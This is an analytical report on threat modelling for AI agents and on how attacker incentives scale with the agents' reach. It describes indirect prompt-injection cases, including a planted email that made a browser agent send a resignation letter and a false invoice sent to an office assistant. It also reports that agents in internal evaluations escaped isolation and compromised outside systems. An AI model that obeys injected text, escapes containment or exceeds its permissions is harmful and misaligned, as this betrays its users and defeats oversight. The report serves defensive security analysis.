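# Threat modelling for AI agents and how attackers' incentives grow with the agents' reach

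## AI agents, attacks on them, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions over several steps and carries them out through tools. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, running code or making a payment. As part of their work, agents also read material from strangers, including incoming mail and web pages. Anyone who steers an agent through that material can use the agent's permissions. Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance who might attack an agent, what they would want, what they could do, and which attacks therefore deserve attention.

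The running example is a fictional AI office assistant that works for one employee of an ordinary company. It can read her email, open web pages, search the company's documents and make small payments, up to a limit the company sets. Its tools are common ones.

### How an agent works

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay a caterer's invoice if the amount matches the quote. The software around the model first assembles a single text, called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the employee's request. The model continues that text with a tool call, in this case a request to search the mailbox for messages from the caterer. The software runs the search and adds the messages to the end of the context.

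The model then runs again on the longer text and calls the next tool, here a search of the company's documents for the quote. Such a search often uses a retriever, which converts the query into a list of numbers, finds stored passages with similar lists, and copies those passages into the context. Once the context contains both the invoice and the quote, the model can call the payment tool, which returns a confirmation as more text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

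The model only produces text. Spending money requires the payment tool and its credentials, so the harm a bad decision can do depends on which tools the operator has connected. Each turn of the loop adds text from someone new: the developer, the employee, the caterer, a colleague whose file turned up in the search, the unknown owner of a web page. The company trusts these people to very different degrees, but all their text goes into the same model input.

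### Why commands and data get mixed up

Developers try to keep text from different sources separate. They wrap each piece of text in tags that state its role, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's and to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. But the model receives the tags and the text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

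In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Since the wording was the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, run through the model gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning under the correct tags and 83 per cent with no tags. It still scored 85 per cent when they labelled the entire conversation as user input, which shows that style had more influence than the label.

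Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the same measure of the model's confusion about roles was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. But in another of their experiments, a web page contained a plain command falsely presented as the user's, and most of the models obeyed it in at most 2 per cent of runs, though one did so in 26 per cent. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance largely to training on familiar attacks, which would leave models vulnerable to unfamiliar wording. In support, they cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

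Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine cannot treat the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they process all text by predicting the next token, with no separation between instructions and data.

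Prompt injection exploits this. NIST's *prompt injection*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read later, so that the agent follows him instead of its user without his ever interacting with the system directly. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him for interview. For the office assistant, the equivalent is an email that looks like an invoice and contains a sentence telling the assistant where to send the money.

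OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a fuller case, involving the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses. In one attack it found, a malicious email was already in a user's inbox when the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while doing this, treated its text as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where an injection causes an agent to take harmful actions.

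Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that an injection can, at worst, do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Researchers disagree about how far better training can close the gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several American universities and other companies, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This conjecture is based on a long record of broken defences, not a proof. OpenAI also considers a complete solution unlikely, but expects repeated automated attacks and retraining to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.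 Still, anyone planning for the office assistant today has to assume that some injections will get through.

### The parts of a threat model

NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of an entity, such as a piece of data, an application or an environment. The result is a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, what they can do, and which attacks therefore matter. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For agents, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget, and to add the assets and trust boundaries.

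| Part | Question | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protection? | Mail, company documents, money within the payment limit, the credentials behind each tool, the assistant's obedience to its user |
| Goals | What does the adversary want? | To steal a document, divert a payment, run up costs or plant instructions that last |
| Access | Where can the adversary put text or code? | Anyone can email the employee or publish a web page; few can edit the company's documents |
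| Knowledge | What does the adversary know about the agent? | Perhaps only that one exists; perhaps the exact product, which he can buy and practise on |
| Budget | How much time, money and skill can the adversary spend? | Anything from an afternoon to months of a team's work |
| Trust boundaries | Where do data or authority pass between parties trusted to different degrees? | From inbox, web page or document into the context; from the context to the payment tool |

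The entries in a threat model depend on one another. A stranger can cross the boundary between inbox and context by sending an email, but placing an instruction in the company's own documents requires permission to edit them. Dehghantanha sorts adversaries into five classes along these lines, from unprivileged outsiders to the agent's own developers. Many boundaries are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary infrastructure. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, lists the boundaries between memory and a new session and between a software registry and a developer, alongside the more obvious one between outside content and the context.

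A threat model also has to state what the defender takes for granted. The trusted computing base is the set of components that everything else depends on working correctly, and experts disagree about whether it should include the model. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the developer's instructions, but treats the model's output as untrusted code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out altogether and doesn't even assume that it is free of back doors. The choice matters because a payment limit that exists only as a sentence in the office assistant's instructions holds only as long as the model follows it. If the payment service enforces the limit instead, it holds whatever the model does, provided that the service works correctly and the agent can't bypass it.

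### What counts as an attack

Reports about agent security often use "attack" for different things. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. A proof of concept is a working attack that researchers demonstrate. An attempted attack is one that a real adversary launches at a real target without success. In a successful attack, the adversary gets the system to do something its owner did not authorise. A thief who sends the office assistant a false invoice has made an attempted attack if the payment service refuses the transfer, and a successful one if the money is sent.

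The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) draws similar lines for its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept from "active exploitation". It includes attempts, and it classes a successful attack on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up, as an attempt because the attacker gets no real information. An entry in the catalogue is therefore evidence that someone attacked, but there may have been no victim. CISA's definition refers to malicious code running without the owner's permission. This fits agents awkwardly, because an injection can be ordinary prose and the agent then uses permissions it legitimately holds. The test for agents has to be whether someone planted the text intending a real agent to obey it, and whether an agent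 then did something its user had not authorised.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of maturity for these techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these levels. The "realized" level does not show how often a technique has been used or against which products.

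These distinctions make some figures less impressive. Truong-Le and colleagues count 284 attacks on agents, but each is a distinct mechanism that may have been used in many incidents or none. The resignation letter was a proof of concept. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven "real-world attacks", one of which used ChatGPT's memory feature to send a user's later conversations to an outside server. Both the product and the flaw were real, but the account of that attack identifies no victim.

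### Reach, and the claim about incentives

What an attacker could gain by compromising a kind of agent depends on its *reach*, a working term that covers breadth and authority. Breadth is the number of users, organisations or sessions one attack could affect. Authority is what a single compromised agent may read, change, spend or control.

An agent's breadth and authority can vary independently. A free service that summarises web pages for fifty million people but can only display text has enormous breadth and little authority. A poisoned page could slant the summary for everyone who looks at it, but could not move files or money. An agent that can release supplier payments of any size for one company has much more authority and far less breadth. An attack built for it may be useless anywhere else, but a single success could still cost millions. The office assistant has modest authority,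 and its breadth depends on how many firms have bought the same product, because an email that fools one copy may well fool the others. Operators can also change either breadth or authority separately. OpenAI advises users of its browser to keep the agent logged out of websites whenever a task does not need an account, which reduces the agent's authority without reducing its number of users.

This report tests the claim that incentives to attack agents rise with the agents' reach. OpenAI asserts the part about authority when it writes that its browser agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it does more for the user. Google gave a fuller version in an April 2026 security post. It argued that attackers weigh effort against gain, and that prompt injection was long not worth the effort because it was difficult and hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably.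 Now, according to Google, more capable agents are worth more to whoever hijacks them, and attackers have begun to automate their work, which reduces the effort. Both companies sell agents, and both were describing what they expect.

The claim concerns outsiders who attack agents. It does not cover criminals who use AI to attack other people, or agents that do harm with no outside attacker, as when agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

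The definition of reach also doesn't imply that attackers' incentives grow with it. Greater reach gives an attacker more to gain, but the expected return also depends on the chance of success and the resources an attack takes, and the owner of a powerful agent has good reason to guard it better. Observers can see attacks but not incentives, and attacks could increase simply because there are more agents to attack, even if each one is no more tempting than before.

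## Why attackers follow adoption, and what cheaper attacks change

What an attack would earn is a rough measure of the incentive to launch it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, estimate it with a short equation for criminals who want money:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

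An exploit is the code or text that makes use of a vulnerability. The equation counts only the people whom the attack actually affects. With agents it helps to separate the targets an attacker reaches from those on which the attack works, because an agent may ignore an injected instruction and a payment service may refuse a transfer. That gives the *expected return*:

expected return = (targets reached × chance of success × gain per success) − cost of the attack

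An agent's breadth affects the number of targets, while its authority mainly affects the gain per successful attack. The formula fits thieves better than spies, because a government that wants one minister's mail may keep spending long after a thief would give up. Carlini and colleagues deliberately leave out attackers who act from curiosity, ideology or national interest.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that cost is the main limit on criminals. He counts the work of finding victims and turning access into money as part of the cost, and averages the gain over every attempt, including the failures. If attacks were free, he reasons, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. He mentions a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned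 its owners only $2.7 million. Turning access into money can be the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule can receive only one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce, so thieves are limited more by the supply of mules than by the supply of passwords. An agent that can make payments may spare a thief some of this work, but the thief still has to get away with the money.

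### Why small products make poor targets

An attacker has to understand a program before exploiting it, and that takes about as long whether the program has a thousand users or a million. Carlini and colleagues therefore model the cost of an attack as a fixed amount, plus an extra amount for products that others have already tested heavily. An application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. They estimate that even if the up-front cost is only $1,000, the attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect a profit.

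The same goes for the office assistant. An attacker who wants it to pay a false invoice has to learn which tools it has, how it presents an email to the model and when it asks the employee to confirm a payment, and then try different wordings until one works. The attacker does this once for each product, however many firms have bought it.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly this favours large targets. Suppose a popular assistant has 10 million users, an attack on it works 0.1 per cent of the time, and each success is worth $20. An attacker who reaches every user takes $200,000. If the attack cost $50,000 to develop, he makes a profit of $150,000. Now suppose a niche assistant has 10,000 users, is ten times easier to fool, and costs a tenth as much to attack. An attacker who reaches every user succeeds 100 times and takes $2,000, but has spent $5,000. He loses $3,000 even though the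 niche assistant is less well protected.

### How many Macs were worth attacking?

Apple's computers once offered a rare chance to test this kind of reasoning against events. For years, criminals wrote malicious software (malware) almost exclusively for Windows. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would change. Andy Greenberg explained the calculation in *Forbes* in April 2012. O'Donnell assumed that all Windows users and no Mac users ran antivirus software, that the software caught 80 per cent of new malware, and that every infected computer was worth the same amount.

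Let *f* be the share of computers that are not Macs and *v* the value of infecting one computer. Malware for Windows gets past the antivirus software 20 per cent of the time, so it earns (1 − 0.8) × *f* × *v*. Malware for Macs meets no antivirus software and earns (1 − *f*) × *v*. The two are equally attractive when

(1 − 0.8)*f* = 1 − *f*

The value *v* cancels out. Adding *f* to both sides gives 1.2*f* = 1, so *f* is 5/6 and the Macs' share is 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. A criminal does better attacking Windows when the Macs' share is below that, even though four out of five attacks on Windows fail. More generally, if antivirus software blocks a fraction *b* of attacks on Windows, Macs become the better target once their share passes (1 − *b*)/(2 − *b*). Better protection for Windows therefore makes Macs more attractive to attackers.

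Mass infection came earlier than the model predicted. In April 2012 a malicious program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. Rik Farrow, writing in the magazine ;login: (2012), put the Mac's share at about 11 per cent and noted that, by O'Donnell's figure, its users should have been safe for a while longer. In Greenberg's article, O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software having become more effective than he had assumed. For the threshold to be 11 per cent, the software would have to block about 88 per cent of attacks, since 0.11/0.89 is roughly 0.12. Greenberg found a test from March 2012 in which even the worst product detected 93.1 per cent of malware samples. A 93 per cent detection rate gives a threshold of 6.5 per cent, which Apple had passed years before.

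The best product in the same test detected 99.7 per cent of samples, which would lower the threshold to a market share of about 0.3 per cent. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, Macs made up less than 1.5 per cent of desktop computers and less than 3.5 per cent of laptops in 2003. With the test's higher detection rates, then, the model predicts that criminals would have turned to Macs long before they did. The test also used a fixed collection of samples, while O'Donnell's assumption was about new variants, which may be harder to catch. Nobody knows which detection rate criminals faced, and small changes in it shift the predicted date by years.

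The Mac's share is also uncertain. Scientific American put it at roughly 7 per cent worldwide and more than 10 per cent in the United States. The security blog Securelist estimated a little over 5 per cent worldwide for 2011. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* cited a February 2011 count of visitors to popular websites that found between 11.7 and 17.6 per cent in several countries. When criminals began selling a kit for building Mac malware that year, Computerwoche reported that O'Donnell's prediction seemed to be coming true. A year later, Flashback made the prediction look too cautious. If the Mac's share was 5 per cent, antivirus software would have had to block about 95 per cent of attacks to make Macs the better target.

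The model also leaves out some of the work and expense of an attack, which probably matter as much as these uncertainties. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that an attacker who changes platforms has to learn new skills and buy new software, and that criminals who targeted Windows already had markets and toolkits. That would delay a move to Macs. But Flashback had an easy way in through a flaw in Java, a system for running programs on different kinds of computer. Apple left the flaw open for 48 days after Oracle, Java's owner, issued its own fix. Attackers could have learned of the flaw from Oracle's fix and used it on machines that were still exposed.

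Securelist pointed out that researchers had published many usable flaws in Apple's software as early as 2007, and that criminals had shown little interest. The Mac was open to attack for years and criminals mostly left it alone until it had more users, which supports O'Donnell's general idea better than his 16.7 per cent figure does. Mac malware then became routine. In a 2021 court case about app stores, Apple's Craig Federighi called the amount of it unacceptable and said that some infections affected hundreds of thousands of people a week, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. He was arguing that the iPhone's tighter controls were necessary, so he had a reason to stress the Mac's troubles.

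### The same sum for agents

Suppose two agent platforms split a market. The larger has 80 per cent of the users and blocks 98 per cent of attacks, while the smaller has the other 20 per cent and blocks 90 per cent. An attack on the larger platform then succeeds against 1.6 per cent of all users (0.80 × 0.02), and an attack on the smaller one succeeds against 2 per cent (0.20 × 0.10). If victims are worth the same on both platforms and the attacks cost the same, an attacker takes in 25 per cent more by targeting the smaller platform.

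The ranking reverses if the larger platform blocks 97 per cent of attacks instead of 98, which raises its figure to 0.024. Measured block rates for agents aren't nearly accurate enough to settle a difference of one point, since adaptive attacks can beat models with near-perfect scores. Market share helps an attacker choose between platforms, but the decision to attack at all depends partly on the absolute number of users. If both platforms double their users, their relative appeal stays the same, but an attack on either one brings in twice as much for the same development cost.

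Agents also differ from O'Donnell's computers in a way that favours the attacker. If an agent blocks 98 per cent of malicious emails, each email may have a 2 per cent chance against each copy of the agent, or 2 per cent of the emails may work against nearly every copy, because all the copies run the same model with the same instructions. In the second case, an attacker who has bought the product can test emails on his own copy until he finds one that works, then send only that one. The block rate then mostly determines how long he has to search. What he spends on the search doesn't depend on the number of users, so he recovers it sooner on a platform with more of them.

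O'Donnell treats market share as given, but users can leave a platform that attackers keep hitting. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models users choosing between two platforms and attackers choosing which to target. In equilibrium, the ratio of the platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. In the example above, the smaller platform is five times as vulnerable, so the larger should have √5, or about 2.2, times as many users, a share of roughly 69 per cent rather than 80. To hold 80 per cent, four times its rival's share, the larger platform would have to be one-sixteenth as vulnerable.

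The square root appears because market share enters the attacker's payoff twice in Arce's game, once as the chance that users have picked the platform and once as the value of its network. The exact figure therefore shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Companies also probably don't switch agents over security as readily as the model requires. But the model does explain why a popular product may not stay easy to attack, because its owner has to spend more on security to keep its users. Comparisons of attack counts with user numbers already include the effect of that spending, so a popular, well-defended agent might suffer few successful attacks even though attackers want it badly.

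### Attacking everyone or attacking someone

The worked example assumed that reaching 10 million people costs no more than building the attack. For some attacks that is nearly true. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Ordinary phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and viruses that spread by themselves are scalable. The cost of a targeted attack, which Herley also calls non-scalable, grows in proportion to the number of targets. Examples are frauds that need a long correspondence with each victim and password guesses based on research into a person's life.

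Scalable attacks are the ones most people see, but they are a minority of the possible types, because an attack can't scale if any step needs human effort for each victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is her dog's name. Knowing the dog's name would open the occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth, so an attack that works on one person can still lose money at scale.

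At a 2010 conference, Herley explained that the rewards of a scalable attack grow in line with the number of targets while its costs grow more slowly, and "you attack everyone as often as possible", as he put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. His paper for the same conference, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that a targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he has to choose victims who are worth much more than average and be able to identify them. Wealth is a useful criterion because a small number of people hold most of it. By the paper's figures, fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is safe from a targeted attacker most of the time, even if they are careless.

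Herley notes that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals who copy it. An injection that works on a popular agent may therefore be useful only briefly, especially if the vendor can update every copy at once. The attacker has to earn back the development cost in that time.

Both kinds of attack are possible against the office assistant. A thief could send the same false invoice to every address he can find and hope that some belong to firms with the assistant. Or he could study one firm, learn who its caterer is and what a normal bill looks like, and write an invoice that fits. The tailored invoice is more likely to work, but he has to repeat the research for each new firm. Mass mailing benefits directly when more firms use the assistant, while the return from a tailored invoice depends more on how much a single firm's assistant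 is allowed to spend.

### Sparse victims

A new product gives the targeted attacker a further problem, because most of the people he might attack don't use it. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), works out how much this hurts him. He calls a target viable if attacking it yields a net gain, *G*. Attacking anyone else wastes the cost of the attempt, *C*. The density, *d*, is the fraction of the population that is viable. Attacking everyone pays only if the gains from viable targets exceed the losses on the rest:

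*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*, or equivalently *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

If 1 per cent of people are viable targets, each success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose targets by what he can see of them, such as job, address or employer. Because these signs are imperfect, a strict standard makes him miss viable targets and a lax one makes him waste effort on hopeless ones. He does best by relaxing the standard until the gain from the next few viable targets only just covers the cost of attacking the hopeless ones that come with them. As viable targets become rarer, he has to tighten the standard, so he finds a smaller share of the few that remain.

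In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack is worth nine times the cost of an attempt. The attacker is fairly good at recognising viable targets. Given one viable and one non-viable target at random, he rates the viable one higher 90 per cent of the time. When one person in ten is viable, he does best with a strategy that reaches about 82 per cent of the viable targets, or 8.2 per cent of the population. When one in a hundred is viable, his best strategy reaches 34 per cent of them, or 0.34 per cent of the population, so a tenfold drop in density reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

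The drop is steeper when viable targets are rarer. If the attacker is equally good at judging targets and the gain is 100 times the cost, going from one viable target in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold, and Herley says the reduction can be much greater. Even at one in 100,000, the attacker would find only a handful of profitable victims among 200 million people. He also can't easily get better at recognising viable targets, because that takes many examples and he has found hardly any.

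An attacker can also run out of money through bad luck, even if the attack would be profitable in the long run. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20. An attacker who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that all of them fail.

These figures come from a model whose distributions Herley assumed rather than fitted to crime records, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If only one company in 100,000 lets an assistant make payments, a criminal who has to research each company will probably leave such assistants alone. The absence of attacks is then poor evidence that the assistants are secure. It is also poor evidence about what will happen later, because if adoption grows tenfold, the number of victims worth attacking can grow much more than tenfold. Attacks could seem to start suddenly after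 years in which researchers' warnings had not come true.

Low density protects much less against scalable attacks. Sending one more malicious email costs almost nothing, so an attack can be profitable even if most recipients have no agent, provided that the few who do repay the cost of developing it. The attacker can also get targets to identify themselves. Herley argues that Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria because the far-fetched story puts off almost everyone, which lets them spend time only on the few people gullible enough to reply. An instruction hidden in a web page could sort agents similarly. Human readers never notice it, cautious agents ignore it, and an agent that obeys could reveal itself by contacting the attacker's server. The attacker might also look in places where agents are common even if they are rare in the population as a whole, such as the issue tracker of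 a software project whose developers use them.

### When attacks get cheaper

So far, most of the cost of an attack has been human labour, and a program with few users takes no less labour to attack than a popular one. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will change this in two ways. A model could search thousands of little-used programs for simple vulnerabilities that no human has found worth looking for. It could also read what is on each victim's computer and choose the most profitable way to exploit that person. At present, most criminals who break into personal computers do the same thing to every victim. Typically they use ransomware to encrypt the files, then demand money to unlock them. Something else on the computer may be worth much more, but finding it has been too expensive.

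To test the second idea, Carlini and colleagues used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, a US energy company, which have long been public. An ordinary tool for finding sensitive data searched them all for $1.50. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of the items it flagged were correct. Language models did the same job for $60 to $100. They found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of the items they flagged were correct. The extra cost was justified if a single password was worth more than 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues caution that people email passwords much less often now than in 2002, so the count wouldn't apply to a modern mailbox.

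The researchers then tried tailored extortion. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, each employee's mail in turn and asked it to describe everyone the employee corresponded with. The model correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague, which it had to infer from many separate messages. No other model they tried did this reliably. Running it over the full set of mail would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot to spend to find one embarrassing secret.

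To search little-used software, the researchers chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported possible vulnerabilities in 54 of them, at a total cost of $270. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. In one case, the extension took its settings from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could have bought the address and sent malicious code to every user.

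That comes to $90 per severe vulnerability, before counting the hours of checking. Carlini and colleagues judged that this was still too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals, though a rough comparison suggests it was close to worthwhile. Herley reports that criminals once paid between $100 and $180 for a thousand infected computers in rich countries. At those prices, complete control of the computers of all the users of one such extension would have sold for slightly more than the model cost to run. But a flaw in an extension usually gives less than complete control, and no attack reaches every user.

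These results are from 2025, and the prices are already out of date. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o-mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords. The models they tested couldn't verify their own findings, so people had to check the 54 reports. A model that could verify its findings would remove most of the remaining labour.

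Hijacked agents could make tailored attacks even cheaper. In the Enron test, the attacker pays for the model that reads the mail. An attacker who takes over an office assistant gets a model that already has access to the mailbox, and the victim's company pays to run it. He could instruct it to look for passwords, or for anything the employee would pay to keep quiet. He would still have to get the results out without anyone noticing, and the model might refuse a request that looks like blackmail.

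In Herley's formulas, how strict the attacker has to be depends on (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*. When the density *d* is small, a tenfold fall in *C*, the cost of an attempt, almost exactly cancels a tenfold fall in density. The attacker can be as lax as before, so the number of victims falls only tenfold, in proportion to density, instead of a thousandfold. Cheap tailored attacks therefore remove much of the protection that early adopters get from being few.

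The two invented assistants from earlier show how cheaper attacks affect small products. Developing each attack now costs a tenth as much, and everything else stays the same.

| | Popular assistant | Niche assistant | 1,000 niche assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Takings | $200,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Return at the old cost | $150,000 | −$3,000 | −$3 million |
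| Return at a tenth of the cost | $195,000 | $1,500 | $1.5 million |

The popular assistant is worth slightly more to attackers than before, and it remains 130 times more profitable than any one niche assistant. But each niche assistant is now profitable too, and a thousand of them, with as many users in total as the popular one, yield more profit together. They are profitable only because they are ten times easier to fool. If they were as well protected as the popular assistant, each would bring in only $200, less than the $500 cost of an attack. Carlini and colleagues' argument therefore depends on small products being poorly defended as well as cheap to attack. The browser extensions they studied fit that description, and only one developer answered their warnings about the flaws. A small agent product might be better defended if it runs on a large company's model and inherits that model's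 defences, although it would also share the model's weaknesses.

The argument that criminals will move towards smaller targets is stronger than the evidence that they have. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers and reports of real incidents. It found that most AI-driven attacks on software had taken place only in research settings, while AI-driven attacks on people, such as phishing and faked voices, were already happening on a large scale. This is roughly what one would expect if models first made persuasive text cheaper to produce and only later made vulnerabilities cheaper to find. It counts against the idea that cheap exploitation of obscure software had already arrived by 2025. Guo and colleagues add that most incident reports describe the damage but not how the attackers worked, so AI may have played a part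 that nobody recorded.

In a more recent paper, *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) writes that the cost of AI tools for attackers has fallen dramatically, and treats the cost of adopting them as close to zero. According to Bono, work that used to depend on scarce skill, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, now depends on how much computing power an attacker can buy. The paper uses these claims as premises of a mathematical model and doesn't measure them, so it shows what would follow from cheap attacks but not how cheap they have become.

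One of its results is that a defender with many points to protect does much better if signs of an attack at one point help to detect attacks at the others. Otherwise, as the number of points grows and the defender's effort is spread more thinly, the protection at each point shrinks towards nothing. Bono adds that no single organisation sees enough to recognise a campaign against many organisations. The vendor of a popular agent can learn from attacks on millions of users, but a thousand small vendors see only a few attacks each, and unless they share what they see, a criminal can use the same trick on all of them.

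Whether cheap attacks weaken the link between breadth and incentive depends on what limits the attacker. Lower costs don't change the expected takings, which rise in proportion to the number of users, so if an attack cost nothing, its return would be exactly proportional to breadth. A criminal who has time for only one project should therefore still choose the popular assistant, and if he is limited by the number of money mules he can recruit, cheaper exploits may change his plans very little. But a criminal who can run a thousand attacks at once will attack every product that brings in more than it costs to attack. A product's size then affects how much he earns from it more than whether he attacks it.

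Present evidence suggests that cheaper attacks mainly reduce the number of users an agent needs to be worth attacking, without making widely used agents less attractive targets. Tailored attacks may even strengthen the link between adoption and attacks, since a program that extracts more money from each victim earns the most where there are the most victims. If this is right, attacks on little-used agents should become more common while attacks on popular ones continue. If attackers instead left popular agents for little-used ones, that would suggest that wide adoption had begun to matter less, most likely because the popular agents were much better defended.

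## When control over money and infrastructure attracts attackers

Besides breadth, an agent's reach includes its authority. It may seem obvious that an agent able to move money or run a pumping station will attract attackers, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Greater authority makes a single compromise yield more.
2. Attackers can turn that yield into something they want.
3. They can find targets that have this authority.
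4. The gain exceeds the cost of the attack and the risk of punishment.

When an operator gives an agent more permissions, only the first premise becomes true, because the others depend on the attacker. Industrial machinery is a good test of those other premises, because thousands of machines that control physical processes were exposed to the internet for years while criminals took almost no interest in them.

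### What attackers want

Herley separates attacks made for money from those with other motives. A thief who gets into an account still has to get money out of it, whereas someone who wants attention may need only a few screenshots. In one of his examples, attackers spent several hours breaking into the Twitter and iTunes accounts of the journalist Matt Honan, then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley thinks they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from what they had. The harm to a victim is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's gain, and what counts as a gain depends on the motive.

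| Motive | What counts as a gain | Responds mainly to | What an agent could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Money the attacker can keep | Money | Payments, credentials to sell, a means of extortion |
| Espionage | Information, or access that lasts | The information's political or commercial value | Mail, documents, a place from which to watch |
| Disruption | Damage or stoppage at a useful moment | Physical and political effect | Control of equipment, or of systems a company can't work without |
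| Ideology | Attention for a cause | Political effect, real or apparent | Anything that makes a striking video |
| Curiosity | Getting in, and standing among peers | Neither, for the most part | An unfamiliar system to explore |

Real attackers often have more than one motive. Ransomware gangs disrupt companies to get paid, and governments sometimes support activists whose cause suits them. Distinguishing between motives still matters when deciding what to protect. For example, halving the office assistant's payment limit makes it less attractive to a thief but not to a spy who wants the employee's mail.

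### Authority over money

Authority over payments is the easiest kind for a thief to use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent manage its purchasing. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the logs look normal and the company is slow to notice.

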